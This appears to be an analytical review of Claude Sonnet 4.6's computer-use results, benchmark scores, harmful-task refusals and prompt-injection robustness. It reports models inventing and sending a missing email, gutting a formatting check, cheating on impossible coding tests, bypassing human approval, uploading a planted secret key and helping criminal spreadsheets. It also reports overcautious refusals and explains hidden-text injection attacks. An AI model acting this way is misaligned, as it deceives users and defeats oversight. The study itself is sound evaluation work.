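The formula predicts the actual scores with mixed accuracy. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 253 steps, so the formula predicts a score of about 7%, close to its actual 8.3%. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the short tasks and averaged 190 steps on the long ones, so the formula predicts 32%. It completed only 18.5% when it took one action at a time, so the close match for Sonnet 4.6 is probably luck.

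The rankings are better evidence that scores on short tasks don't predict scores on long ones. MiniMax M3, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Kimi K2.6 all scored one to three points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on the official OSWorld-Verified leaderboard. On the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, their partial scores were only about half of Sonnet 4.6's.

### What the benchmark contains

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, including office work, video editing, engineering design and visa applications. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of them, using online discussions, tutorials and their own work experience. About three-quarters of the tasks involve at least two applications or websites.

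XLANG Lab hosts 31 websites for the tasks, many of them imitations of services such as Gmail and Slack. It renamed most of them, partly so an agent that closed a tab wouldn't go to the real Gmail by mistake. In ten tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. In six, the agent needs to ask the user something, and a language model plays the user.

The completion times are estimates because the two annotators who timed each task gave ranges, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the lab combined the midpoints. Two people also completed each task to check that it was possible, but this doesn't measure how often people would succeed without help.

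At the end of a run, the grader checks the state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints, some worth more than others. The results use two metrics:

- **Full completion** is the share of tasks on which the agent passed every checkpoint. The paper calls this "binary" accuracy.
- **Partial score** is the average share of the available marks that the agent earned per task.

An agent's partial score can be much higher than its full completion rate. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and the errors were independent, its partial score would be 95% but it would fully complete only 25% of the tasks. For example, an expense claim with one wrong account code could get nearly full marks even though the finance department would send it back.

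Scripts do most of the grading. A language model judges the rest, such as whether an email is appropriate, and those judgments make up 11.5% of the total score. XLANG Lab used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, so the model graded a small part of its own work. In a validation test, its judgments matched those of human graders on 98.5% of checkpoints, a higher rate than the other judges the lab tried.

### One expense claim in 493 steps

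In one task, the user has attended the NeurIPS conference, given a talk at Stanford, and now wants the costs reimbursed. The instruction says that the receipts are in the user's email, the charges are in the bank account, and an earlier claim contains the user's personal details. XLANG Lab published one agent's attempt, without naming the model:

1. By step 9, the agent has scrolled through the reimbursement policy to the account codes, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It needs these almost 300 steps later.
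2. At step 10, it opens the inbox, which contains flight, hotel and registration emails. By step 102, it has reached an Airbnb receipt that lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in tax. It has to claim the total, $2,353.99.
3. At step 139, it opens the earlier claim to find the employee number and cost centre, which aren't available anywhere else.
4. At step 249, it filters the bank transactions by "Travel" and compares two flights and two Airbnb stays with the receipts.
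5. At step 274, it runs a Python script that puts images of the evidence into three documents.
6. At step 290, it starts the new claim. It then fills in five expense lines, attaches the documents and chooses an approver.
7. At step 492, it submits the claim, eight steps before the limit.

The attempt earned a partial score of 0.76 and didn't count as complete. The agent made mistakes with the location for the daily allowance and left out some evidence images. The user would have seen a submitted claim with a reference number, and might not have learned of the problems until someone in finance rejected it.

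### The first results

XLANG Lab gave each model up to 500 steps and its highest available thinking setting, except Qwen, which ran with thinking off. "Batched" means the model could send several actions in one step.

| Model | Actions | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.10 |
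| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | Single | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Single | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Single | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

Sonnet 4.6's 8.3% completion rate means it finished nine tasks, although two tables in the paper's appendix list ten. The standard error is about 2.7 points, so the difference doesn't matter much. Each attempt cost $22.30, which works out to about $268 per completed task.

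More thinking helped Sonnet 4.6 make more progress on tasks but not complete more of them. At medium effort, according to Snorkel AI, it completed 9.3% of the tasks with a partial score of 33.9%, at $14.40 per task. That is about $155 per completed task, much less than at maximum effort. Allowing more steps did raise the completion rate, which at maximum effort was 4.6% with a limit of 150 steps, 6.5% with 300 and 8.3% with 500.

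The test set-up may have lowered Sonnet 4.6's results. XLANG Lab capped the model's output at 16,000 tokens, a limit that Anthropic later raised when it retested the model on short tasks. The lab also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 with batched actions, which raised the full-completion rate for both Opus models.

Longer tasks were harder, but Sonnet 4.6 did badly even on the shortest ones.

| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
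|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 12.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 14.3% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 9.5% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sonnet 4.6 completed only three of the 25 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, so length can't fully explain its failures. Its zero on the 17 longest tasks is weak evidence by itself that length matters, because an agent with a steady 10% success rate would fail all 17 about one time in six. The results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are stronger evidence, because both did much better on the shortest tasks and still got zero on the longest.

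### Why the agents failed

XLANG Lab concluded that the agents could generally click and write code well enough, but lost track of what the task required. In one task, an accountant asks the agent to complete a purchase-order form according to a manager's chat messages. While the agent works, the manager raises the hardware budget from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice the new messages and correct entries that were right when it made them. Sonnet 4.6 was especially weak at tasks like this. Its partial score on the ten tasks with changing information was 22.0%, less than half of what Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored.

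One task, a visa application, tests whether the agent asks for help. The applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate, while weaker agents submitted an incomplete application. Sonnet 4.6 did relatively well on the six tasks where the agent needed to ask a question. Its partial score of 51.9% was about the same as Opus 4.7's, though six tasks are too few to conclude much more.

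Some tasks are difficult for an agent that works from screenshots because the screen changes before it can click. On a hotel-booking site, for example, an advertisement keeps moving, so its close button is somewhere else by the time the agent clicks. Sonnet 4.6's partial score on the six tasks with moving screens was 4.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 57.8%, but it used code to avoid the problem in at least two of them, so its score doesn't show that it could click a moving button.

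The agents also spent little of their effort, less than 7%, on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour in each run, and people checked its labels. In 84 of Sonnet 4.6's 108 runs, the model stopped or declared the task done while important work or checks remained. Step or time limits seriously affected only 13 runs. So for most failures, a higher limit would help only if the model also learned to keep checking.

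XLANG Lab's view that basic screen control wasn't the problem fits GPT-5.5 better than Sonnet 4.6. According to the labels, Sonnet 4.6 had trouble reading or locating things on the screen in 57 runs, compared with 22 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, so it had fewer chances to misread the screen.

Some failures may also be due to errors in the benchmark. 46 of Sonnet 4.6's runs are labeled as having a plausible mismatch between the agent's work and the recorded or scored state. In the visa task, Opus 4.7 submitted a corrected application but still lost marks because of a grading problem. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 failed runs from five other web, business and desktop benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Among the genuine failures, poor planning and checking were more common than errors in carrying out actions,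 which agrees with XLANG Lab's findings.

A run can also get full marks despite a safety problem, because the benchmark reports safety problems separately. In one such run, Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code to GitLab. At step 56, it found a secret access key in one file, which XLANG Lab had planted as a test. It uploaded the file anyway, and at step 391 treated the file's presence on GitLab as a sign of success.

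### Results since June

Later reports often give only the partial score. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists partial scores of 62.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.0% for Sai, an agent from Simular. The comparable partial score for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%. Comparing the newer results with Opus 4.8's 20.6% instead would greatly exaggerate the progress.

Cross (2026) made this mistake in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, writing that Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human intervention, but Sai fully completed 28.3%. Sai's partial score was about ten points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it completed only about one more task.

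| Model or agent | Full completion | Partial score | Source and set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
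| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, on a subset that works offline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Google, best of three runs on the offline subset |

These results don't form a single ranking. The benchmark has had at least two releases, in June and August, with different tasks and grading. Snorkel AI lists both Opus 5 results at maximum effort with batched actions. It doesn't explain the 13-point gap between them, though the different releases could explain it. Meta's own test of Muse Spark 1.3 gave 32.0% full completion, seven points below the figure on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. Simular and Snorkel AI both helped create the benchmark, so neither is a fully independent tester.

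Outside harnesses differ in further ways. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that combines screen actions with typed commands. Its developers used one Qwen model as the agent, the judge and the simulated user, whereas XLANG Lab used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and the simulated user.

Even with these problems, the improvement since June is large. The lower of the two Opus 5 results is almost 11 points above Opus 4.8's best full-completion rate and nearly four times Sonnet 4.6's. Agents may also be getting faster. OpenAI reported that, in tests that simulated delays, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75.

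Neither leaderboard has a result for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in early December. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

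## What does it do when a task is blocked or harmful?

When Sonnet 4.6 can't do a computer task as instructed, it sometimes works around the obstacle without asking the user. In Anthropic's tests, it did this more often than earlier Claude models, but less when told not to. The evidence on harmful requests is mixed. Anthropic first reported that the model refused 99.38% of harmful computer tasks, but later reported 84.82% on a test of the same kind and size. In a separate small audit, the model did spreadsheet work for obviously criminal businesses.

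### Tasks that can't be done as asked

Anthropic edited some of its simulated computers so that the intended way of doing each task no longer worked. It also planted a shortcut that the user obviously wouldn't want the model to take, such as a hidden API or login details for getting past a sign-in page. The model should stop and tell the user about the problem.

Anthropic introduced this test with Opus 4.6 and looked for two kinds of bad behaviour. The model could take the planted shortcut, or it could be over-eager and find some other way round the problem that the user probably didn't intend. Opus 4.6 took the planted shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5, but it was more over-eager.

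Anthropic found Sonnet 4.6 "substantially more likely" than previous models to use such over-eager workarounds by default, but didn't consider the workarounds themselves much more worrying. In one task, the user asked the model to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox. Sonnet 4.6 occasionally wrote the email itself, using invented information, and sent it.

Opus 4.6 had done the same thing, and Anthropic gives two more examples from that model. When asked to label an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and an issue to label. When a web page was broken, it often ran JavaScript or used an exposed API, even though it had been told to use only the GUI. Working around a broken page this way might be harmless in some offices, but inventing an email never would be.

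### Why a made-up step is worse than a failure

Suppose a manager asks the model to forward Tuesday's quote from Halden Marine to the finance team, but the supplier sent it to a colleague instead. If the model reports that it can't find the email, the manager loses a minute. If it makes up a plausible quote and sends that, the "Sent" folder will contain a message with the right subject, and taking a screenshot to check the result, as Anthropic recommends, would only confirm that the email went out. The finance team might then approve a purchase at a price the supplier never offered.

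OSWorld-Verified reveals little about this risk, because most of its impossible tasks involve a missing software feature, not a missing email or file.

The closest outside evidence of over-eagerness comes from the ClawBench study, in which Sonnet 4.6 entered a made-up phone number on a charity's site. The study wasn't testing for over-eagerness, so this case doesn't show how common it is.

### How much an instruction helps

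Anthropic also ran the blocked tasks with system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) that either encouraged or discouraged over-eager behaviour. The prompt that discouraged it had not curbed the behaviour in Opus 4.6, but Anthropic reported that it "could easily mitigate" the problem in Sonnet 4.6.

Later figures suggest that the problem continued. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists how often models used unwanted workarounds in GUI tasks when the prompt discouraged doing so. The rate was 20.6% for Sonnet 4.6, 31.6% for Opus 4.6 and 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The summary calls this behaviour "hacking", so the rates may not cover exactly the same actions as Anthropic's February results.

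Even then, Sonnet 4.6 ignored the instruction in about one run in five. Anthropic designed these tasks to be impossible, so this rate doesn't show how often ordinary office jobs would go wrong. But missing files and broken pages are common enough at work that a developer shouldn't rely on the prompt alone. Requiring a person's approval before the model sends an email would catch some invented messages, if the person checks the contents.

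The default behaviour also matters because the person using an agent often can't see or change its system prompt. If the developer hasn't added a line such as "If a file or email is missing, say so and stop", the user gets the more over-eager behaviour.

### Better behaviour in coding

Sonnet 4.6 was more careful when writing software. Anthropic tested it on more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some with an incentive to take a risky action, such as overwriting a colleague's work. It scored higher on safety than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it was more likely to raise concerns and ask for confirmation. It also consistently read files before editing them and checked its changes.

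The screen may be only part of the reason for the difference, since the coding scenarios covered many ordinary situations, while every GUI task in the over-eagerness test was impossible. Anthropic also has a set of impossible programming problems, which is a closer comparison. On each problem, a model can either give up or cheat, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 40% of these problems.

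| Model | Impossible coding problems, no extra prompt | Impossible coding problems, discouraging prompt | GUI tasks, discouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 28% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% | – |

The coding percentages are all consistent with a set of 40 problems. If the set is that size, the discouraging prompt stopped Sonnet 4.6 from cheating on only five of them. The results also vary a lot between reports. *Section 4a* gives Opus 4.6 a cheating rate of 37.5% with the discouraging prompt, while Anthropic reported 23% in February. The differences between the models are therefore too small to rank them on the coding problems, but all four cheated often when they couldn't solve the problem honestly.

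Anthropic's staff also saw over-eager behaviour when they tried early versions of Sonnet 4.6 on real engineering work. When someone asked the model to fetch Slack messages, it searched the computer for login tokens and a key to decrypt cookies. In another case, it got past a code-formatting check by replacing the checking script with an empty one. Anthropic found the worst examples less concerning than those from Opus 4.6, but noted that staff had used Sonnet 4.6 less, so they had fewer chances to see it misbehave.

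### The test of harmful tasks

Anthropic also tests whether its models refuse harmful work when they can use a computer. The test has 112 tasks in three areas: surveillance and unauthorised data collection, making and spreading harmful content, and large-scale abuse of online services. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 refused, for example, to post fake customer reviews on several sites. The models had GUI and command-line tools, but not the extra safeguards that Anthropic can add to its products. Each model tried every task once with extended thinking and once without, for 224 attempts per model.

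| Model | Refusal rate in February 2026 | Refusal rate in later system cards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.38% | 84.82% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.39% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.34% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.08% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.68% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 93.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 89.29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (with thinking only) | – | 85.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 84.68% |
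| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 81.70% |

The February result looked like a large improvement, but the published figures are slightly inconsistent. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.6 refused "all but one malicious request". One failure in 224 attempts would be a refusal rate of 99.55%, but the published rate is 99.38%, which would fit one failure in about 160 attempts. Anthropic may therefore have left some attempts out. The rates for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 don't correspond to a whole number of refusals out of 224 either, although those for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 do.

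The later result casts much more doubt on the 99.38% figure. In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic listed Sonnet 4.6 at 84.82%, which is exactly 190 refusals out of 224, or 34 failures instead of one. The Sonnet 5 card repeats this figure, and neither card explains the change.

Anthropic may have changed some tasks or started grading answers more strictly between February and the Opus 4.8 release. It adopted a stricter grader for some other safety tests in the Opus 4.8 card, but doesn't mention using one for this test. Attempts missing from the February count could also explain part of the difference.

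The later figure is safer to use because it is more recent and matches the stated number of attempts. By that figure, Sonnet 4.6 is about as likely to refuse as Sonnet 5 and less likely than Opus 4.7. The February claim that Sonnet 4.6 was far better than other Claude models at refusing harmful computer tasks no longer has good support.

### Spreadsheets for criminals

In a separate pilot audit, Anthropic used an AI auditor to look for bad behaviour in simple GUI environments. The auditor is a model that invents a scenario, sets up the computer and plays the user. In the Opus 4.6 audit, for example, the auditor had a simulated desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet program, and it could add files for the tested model to find.

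Sonnet 4.6 completed simple spreadsheet tasks that were clearly connected to hacking, organ theft and human trafficking. Anthropic wrote that the model would refuse the same tasks outside a GUI. The model also refused some harmless work for weak reasons. In one case, it declined to work with a company's password-protected personnel files even though the user had given it the password.

Earlier models had the same weakness. In the same kind of audit, Opus 4.6 filled an Excel spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making mustard gas, and Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in GUI settings.

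The audit was small, and Anthropic doesn't report how many scenarios it covered or how often the model failed. It shows that these failures can happen, but not how common they are.

### Why the two tests may disagree

Even a 99% refusal rate on the misuse test would be consistent with the pilot audit's findings. The test measures how often a model refuses a fixed set of 112 tasks, while the auditor can keep looking for scenarios in which the model fails, so it can find serious failures that the test misses.

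The harm may also have been easier to recognise in the misuse test. If a user asks for fake reviews on several websites, the request itself is harmful. Sorting rows or adding up a column is ordinary office work, and only the contents of the spreadsheet show that it helps a trafficker. A model may process the data without checking what it is for. Anthropic hasn't published enough of the tasks to confirm this explanation, but it found that a similar problem largely explained Opus 4.8's worse score on the misuse test. That model was more likely to start a task without checking whether the purpose was harmful, and it often treated requests to collect public data as routine technical work.

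Training could explain why the same request gets a different response in a GUI. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to review its internal findings on Opus 4.6, and it concluded that Opus 4.6 had learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation but hadn't fully learned to do so when using tools. Anthropic called the overall review "largely fair". If Sonnet 4.6 has the same weakness, it might refuse a request that resembles a harmful chat message but not a harmful request that looks like data entry.

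The misuse test also can't detect excessive caution, because all of its tasks are harmful. A model that refused every request would score 100%. The personnel-file case shows why this matters in offices, where staff handle confidential records every day. A customer would need to know how often the model helps with harmful tasks and how often it refuses legitimate ones, and Anthropic hasn't published a GUI test of Sonnet 4.6 that measures both.

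Both tests may make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 can probably recognise when it is being tested more often than it mentions this. In Opus 4.6, awareness of being tested had a moderate effect on behaviour, mainly on whether the model cooperated with misuse.

### Sonnet 5 and other later models

Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, did much better on both problems. Its rate on the GUI tasks was 3.8%, and Anthropic also reported major improvements in resisting misuse through a GUI, where it said progress had been slower. *Section 4a* gives Mythos Preview a score of about 1.4 on the company's 10-point scale of misaligned behaviour in GUI sessions, where lower is better, compared with 2.6 to 2.7 for earlier models. But the clearest theme in feedback from Anthropic's staff was still that the model was over-eager and persistent, and would keep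 trying when it should have waited for a person.

Anthropic included GUI sessions in its main automated audit, which it also ran on Sonnet 5 in June. In about 2,900 sessions, some using a GUI, Sonnet 5 took fewer reckless actions than Sonnet 4.6, was less likely to ignore the user's restrictions, and made fewer false claims to have finished a task. Sonnet 5's system card doesn't separately repeat the blocked-task test, so there is no direct measure of whether it would still invent the missing email.

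Other evidence in the card suggests that it might. Outside testers reported over-eager workarounds when they deliberately withheld a tool or resource. Anthropic also saw a clear increase in made-up information during training, especially when the model lacked the facts to complete a task. One user asked for the total price of three water heaters, as a dollar figure only, but the model had no way to look up the prices. It called its estimates "pure speculation" in its private reasoning, then answered $8,400 without telling the user it was a guess.

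Anthropic was also concerned about how often Sonnet 5 bypassed human approval. In some simulated scenarios, the model created other agents to approve its work or deleted information when it was supposed to ask for confirmation first. An approval step therefore works better if the harness blocks the action until a person agrees.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July, had the best overall results so far on the automated audit. For Sonnet 5.5, the current Sonnet model, the most relevant published result comes from a test in which Anthropic gave models coding tasks with a ready-made answer available on the computer, then measured how often they used it without telling the user. Sonnet 5.5 did this less often than Sonnet 5.

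## How easily can hidden text on a page hijack it?

Sonnet 4.6 is much harder to hijack than Sonnet 4.5, but a skilled attacker can still do it. In Anthropic's February 2026 test of GUI computer use, an automated attacker succeeded on 12.0% of its attempts, or 8.0% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. In a browser test published at the same time, attacks succeeded in 1.29% of scenarios. By June, Anthropic had a new browser test in which attacks by professionals succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 76% of scenarios without safeguards and 5% with them.

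### What a prompt injection is

Suppose a user asks the model to find a pancake recipe and copy the ingredients into an online shopping list. Near the bottom of the recipe page, its author has written a request in small grey print for any AI assistant to add a rubber duck. The user probably never sees it. If the model adds the duck, the page's author has briefly taken control of the model, and the prompt injection has succeeded.

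An ordinary program that copied the recipe would treat that line as more text to copy. A language model receives the user's request and the page in the same conversation, and has to work out which sentences are instructions and who has the right to give them. It can't ignore every instruction on the screen, because some tasks require following them. In OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task, for example, the agent was supposed to follow the manager's chat messages.

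Computer use makes the problem worse because the model reads whatever is on the screen, including advertisements, comments and emails from strangers, and can click and type in accounts where the user is already logged in. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. An agent asked to summarize the inbox reads the instructions and may follow them. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing which of them use an agent.

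When hidden text hijacks the model, the user is the victim, whereas the harmful requests in the previous section came from users who wanted the harm.

### The test with an adaptive attacker

Anthropic tested computer use with Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. Shade improves its attacks by trial and error, with some help from human experts. Anthropic prefers this to a fixed list of known attacks because a model can do well against those and still fail against new ones.

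The attacker had 200 attempts at each goal. Anthropic reported how often a single attempt succeeded and the share of goals the attacker reached at least once. It also ran the test with its safeguards on. These are mainly separate programs, called classifiers, that look for injected instructions and warn the model about them. The table shows the results with extended thinking.

| Model | Single attempt, no safeguards | Within 200 attempts, no safeguards | Single attempt, with safeguards | Within 200 attempts, with safeguards |
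|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 42.9% | 8.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 78.6% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% | 92.9% | 25.2% | 85.7% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the best result in every column, ahead of even the larger Opus 4.6. It did somewhat worse without extended thinking, when attacks succeeded 14.4% of the time on a single attempt and 64.3% of the time within 200 attempts.

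All of the attacker's successes came on fewer than half of the goals, and about 28% of its attempts on those goals worked. If every attempt had the same independent 12% chance of working, the attacker would almost certainly have reached every goal within 200 tries.

### Why the safeguards seem to make it worse

With safeguards on, the attacker's success rate on a single attempt against Sonnet 4.6 fell from 12.0% to 8.0%, but the share of goals it reached within 200 attempts rose from 42.9% to 50.0%. The test had 14 goals, according to Anthropic's Sonnet 5 system card, so the rise is one goal, from six to seven.

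The result for one goal can easily change by chance, because the model fails if any of the 200 attempts succeeds. An attack that works one time in 200 on average has about a 37% chance of failing on all 200 attempts (0.995²⁰⁰), so the same model with the same safeguards could pass in one run and fail in the next.

The June card lists the same results for Sonnet 4.6 without safeguards, but new ones with them. The single-attempt rate fell further, to 6.21%, while the number of goals reached rose to nine. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, though it may have updated the safeguards. With the model's thinking turned off, the safeguards cut the single-attempt rate from 14.4% to 6.32%, but the attacker reached 11 goals, up from nine.

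Chance could explain these increases too, since 14 goals is a very small sample. But the safeguards did more to lower the success rate of each attempt than to stop an attacker with 200 tries. They help a user whose agent comes across one malicious page, though they may give little protection against someone who can keep trying.

### The browser tests

For the February browser test, Anthropic inserted hostile content into pages in 389 simulated web scenarios. The model saw it in a screenshot or when it read the page's text. An adaptive attacker had ten attempts per scenario, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model came across, because a model that got lost on a website would otherwise look safer than it was.

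Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in five of the 389 scenarios, or 1.29%. With the updated safeguards, they succeeded in two, or 0.51%. Attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 49% to 54% of scenarios without safeguards, depending on the thinking mode, but in only 2.06% with the updated ones. A customer who already used the safeguards would therefore have gained much less from the new model than one who used none.

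For the Sonnet 5 system card in June, Anthropic used a new set of 129 scenarios with attacks by professional red-teamers, who are paid to break into systems to find weaknesses that the owner can fix. It chose scenarios in which the model was certain to see the attack. The attacker again had ten attempts at each.

| Model, with thinking | Scenarios lost without safeguards | Scenarios lost with safeguards |
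|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 of 129 (76.0%) | 7 of 129 (5.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 (62.8%) | 1 of 129 (0.8%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 (55.0%) | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 (7.0%) | 0 of 129 |

Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in about one scenario in 80 in February and in three in four on the newer test, most likely because the attacks were better, since the model hadn't changed. Sonnet 4.6 may also have done better in February because it had seen the old scenarios in training. Anthropic said that no model had been trained on the new scenarios but didn't say this about the old ones.

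The safeguards helped much more here than in the desktop test, cutting the number of scenarios in which Sonnet 4.6 was hijacked from 98 to seven. For browser use without them, the June result is a better guide than the 1.29%.

### Why the desktop and browser results differ

The February figures don't show that Sonnet 4.6 was safe in a browser and unsafe on a desktop, because the two tests can't support that comparison.

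The desktop attacker had 200 attempts per goal and the browser attacker had ten, but this explains only part of the gap. Single attempts also succeeded fifty times as often on the desktop (12.0%) as in the browser (0.24%).

The attackers also differed in strength. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 had stopped every attack in an earlier version of the desktop test, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. The new one reached 78.6% of its goals against the same model. Anthropic says this attacker was optimised against Claude in simplified scenarios where the model could always find the injected text. It expects lower success rates in real use, where tasks are more complicated and attackers have fewer advantages.

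With the June attacks, 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in the browser, more than four times the desktop rate. In February the desktop rate had been the higher of the two, so the February gap is weak evidence of whether web pages or desktop programs are more dangerous.

Coding tests had a similar problem. VentureBeat pointed out that attacks on Opus 4.6 never worked in a coding environment but achieved 78.6% of goals in a GUI, and argued that a company's risk depends on where it uses the model. That is sensible in general, but Anthropic's later results make the coding figure less reassuring. In February, no attacks succeeded in Sonnet 4.6's coding scenarios when it used extended thinking, but in June a stronger attacker succeeded in 36 of 40. Anthropic had trained that attacker partly on Sonnet 4.6, so the test was harsher for it than for newer models, but the result shows that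 a zero success rate against one attacker may not hold against a stronger one.

### Sonnet 5 and later models

Anthropic has kept using the 14-goal desktop test, so its results for later models are the easiest to compare. Each model faced 200 attempts at each goal, or 2,800 in total.

| Model, with thinking and no safeguards | Successful attempts | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% (about 336) | 6 of 14 |
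| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (about 200) | 7 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (63) | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% (5) | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2) | 2 of 14 |

Sonnet 5 cut the single-attempt attack success rate by about four-fifths, but attackers still achieved four goals against it, with or without safeguards. Without thinking, its single-attempt rate was 6.04%, so a developer who turns thinking off to save money loses some of the protection. Sonnet 5 was also more cautious, and some Anthropic staff found it too quick to suspect a prompt injection.

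Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 differ by only three successful attempts, which Anthropic says it can't distinguish from noise. The Fable 5.1 results also don't measure that model alone, because a product feature can pass a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier blocks it.

The results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October, are a good reason not to rely on this test alone. Shade succeeded in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts against it, in line with Anthropic's most advanced models. But on a separate benchmark by Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, attackers had a 24.4% chance of hijacking it through a GUI within 15 attempts. Anthropic had trained the Shade attacker on older Claude models, so its attacks may no longer suit the newest ones.

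The Gray Swan benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from a competition in which people tried to make agents leak data, destroy files or send money. Across coding, tool use and computer use, the chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic warns against comparing Sonnet 4.6's score with those of newer models, because Sonnet 4.6 was one of the competition's targets.

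The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129-scenario browser test. Anthropic's online summary of Sonnet 5.5 includes no prompt-injection results.

### Is the remaining risk acceptable?

Anthropic called Sonnet 4.6 a "major improvement in robustness" over Sonnet 4.5. That description is fair when extended thinking is on. The attacker's success rate on a single attempt fell from 41.8% to 12.0%, and the number of goals the attacker reached fell from 13 to 6.

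The improvement was smaller without extended thinking. The single-attempt rate fell from 19.0% for Sonnet 4.5 to 14.4% for Sonnet 4.6, and the attacker reached nine goals instead of 13. Oddly, Sonnet 4.5 was about twice as easy to hijack when it used extended thinking, which makes Sonnet 4.6 look especially good by comparison in that mode.

A major improvement can still leave an unacceptable risk. If a thousand agents each read the same malicious email, an 8% success rate would mean about 80 hijacked agents. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate as a "meaningful risk". Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, a post about Opus 4.5, had said the problem was "far from" solved. In the post's browser test, attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded 1.4% of the time with Anthropic's improved safeguards.

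Anthropic's main reply is that its tests give the attacker unrealistic advantages. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent, can't practise on the exact task, and risks detection with every attempt.

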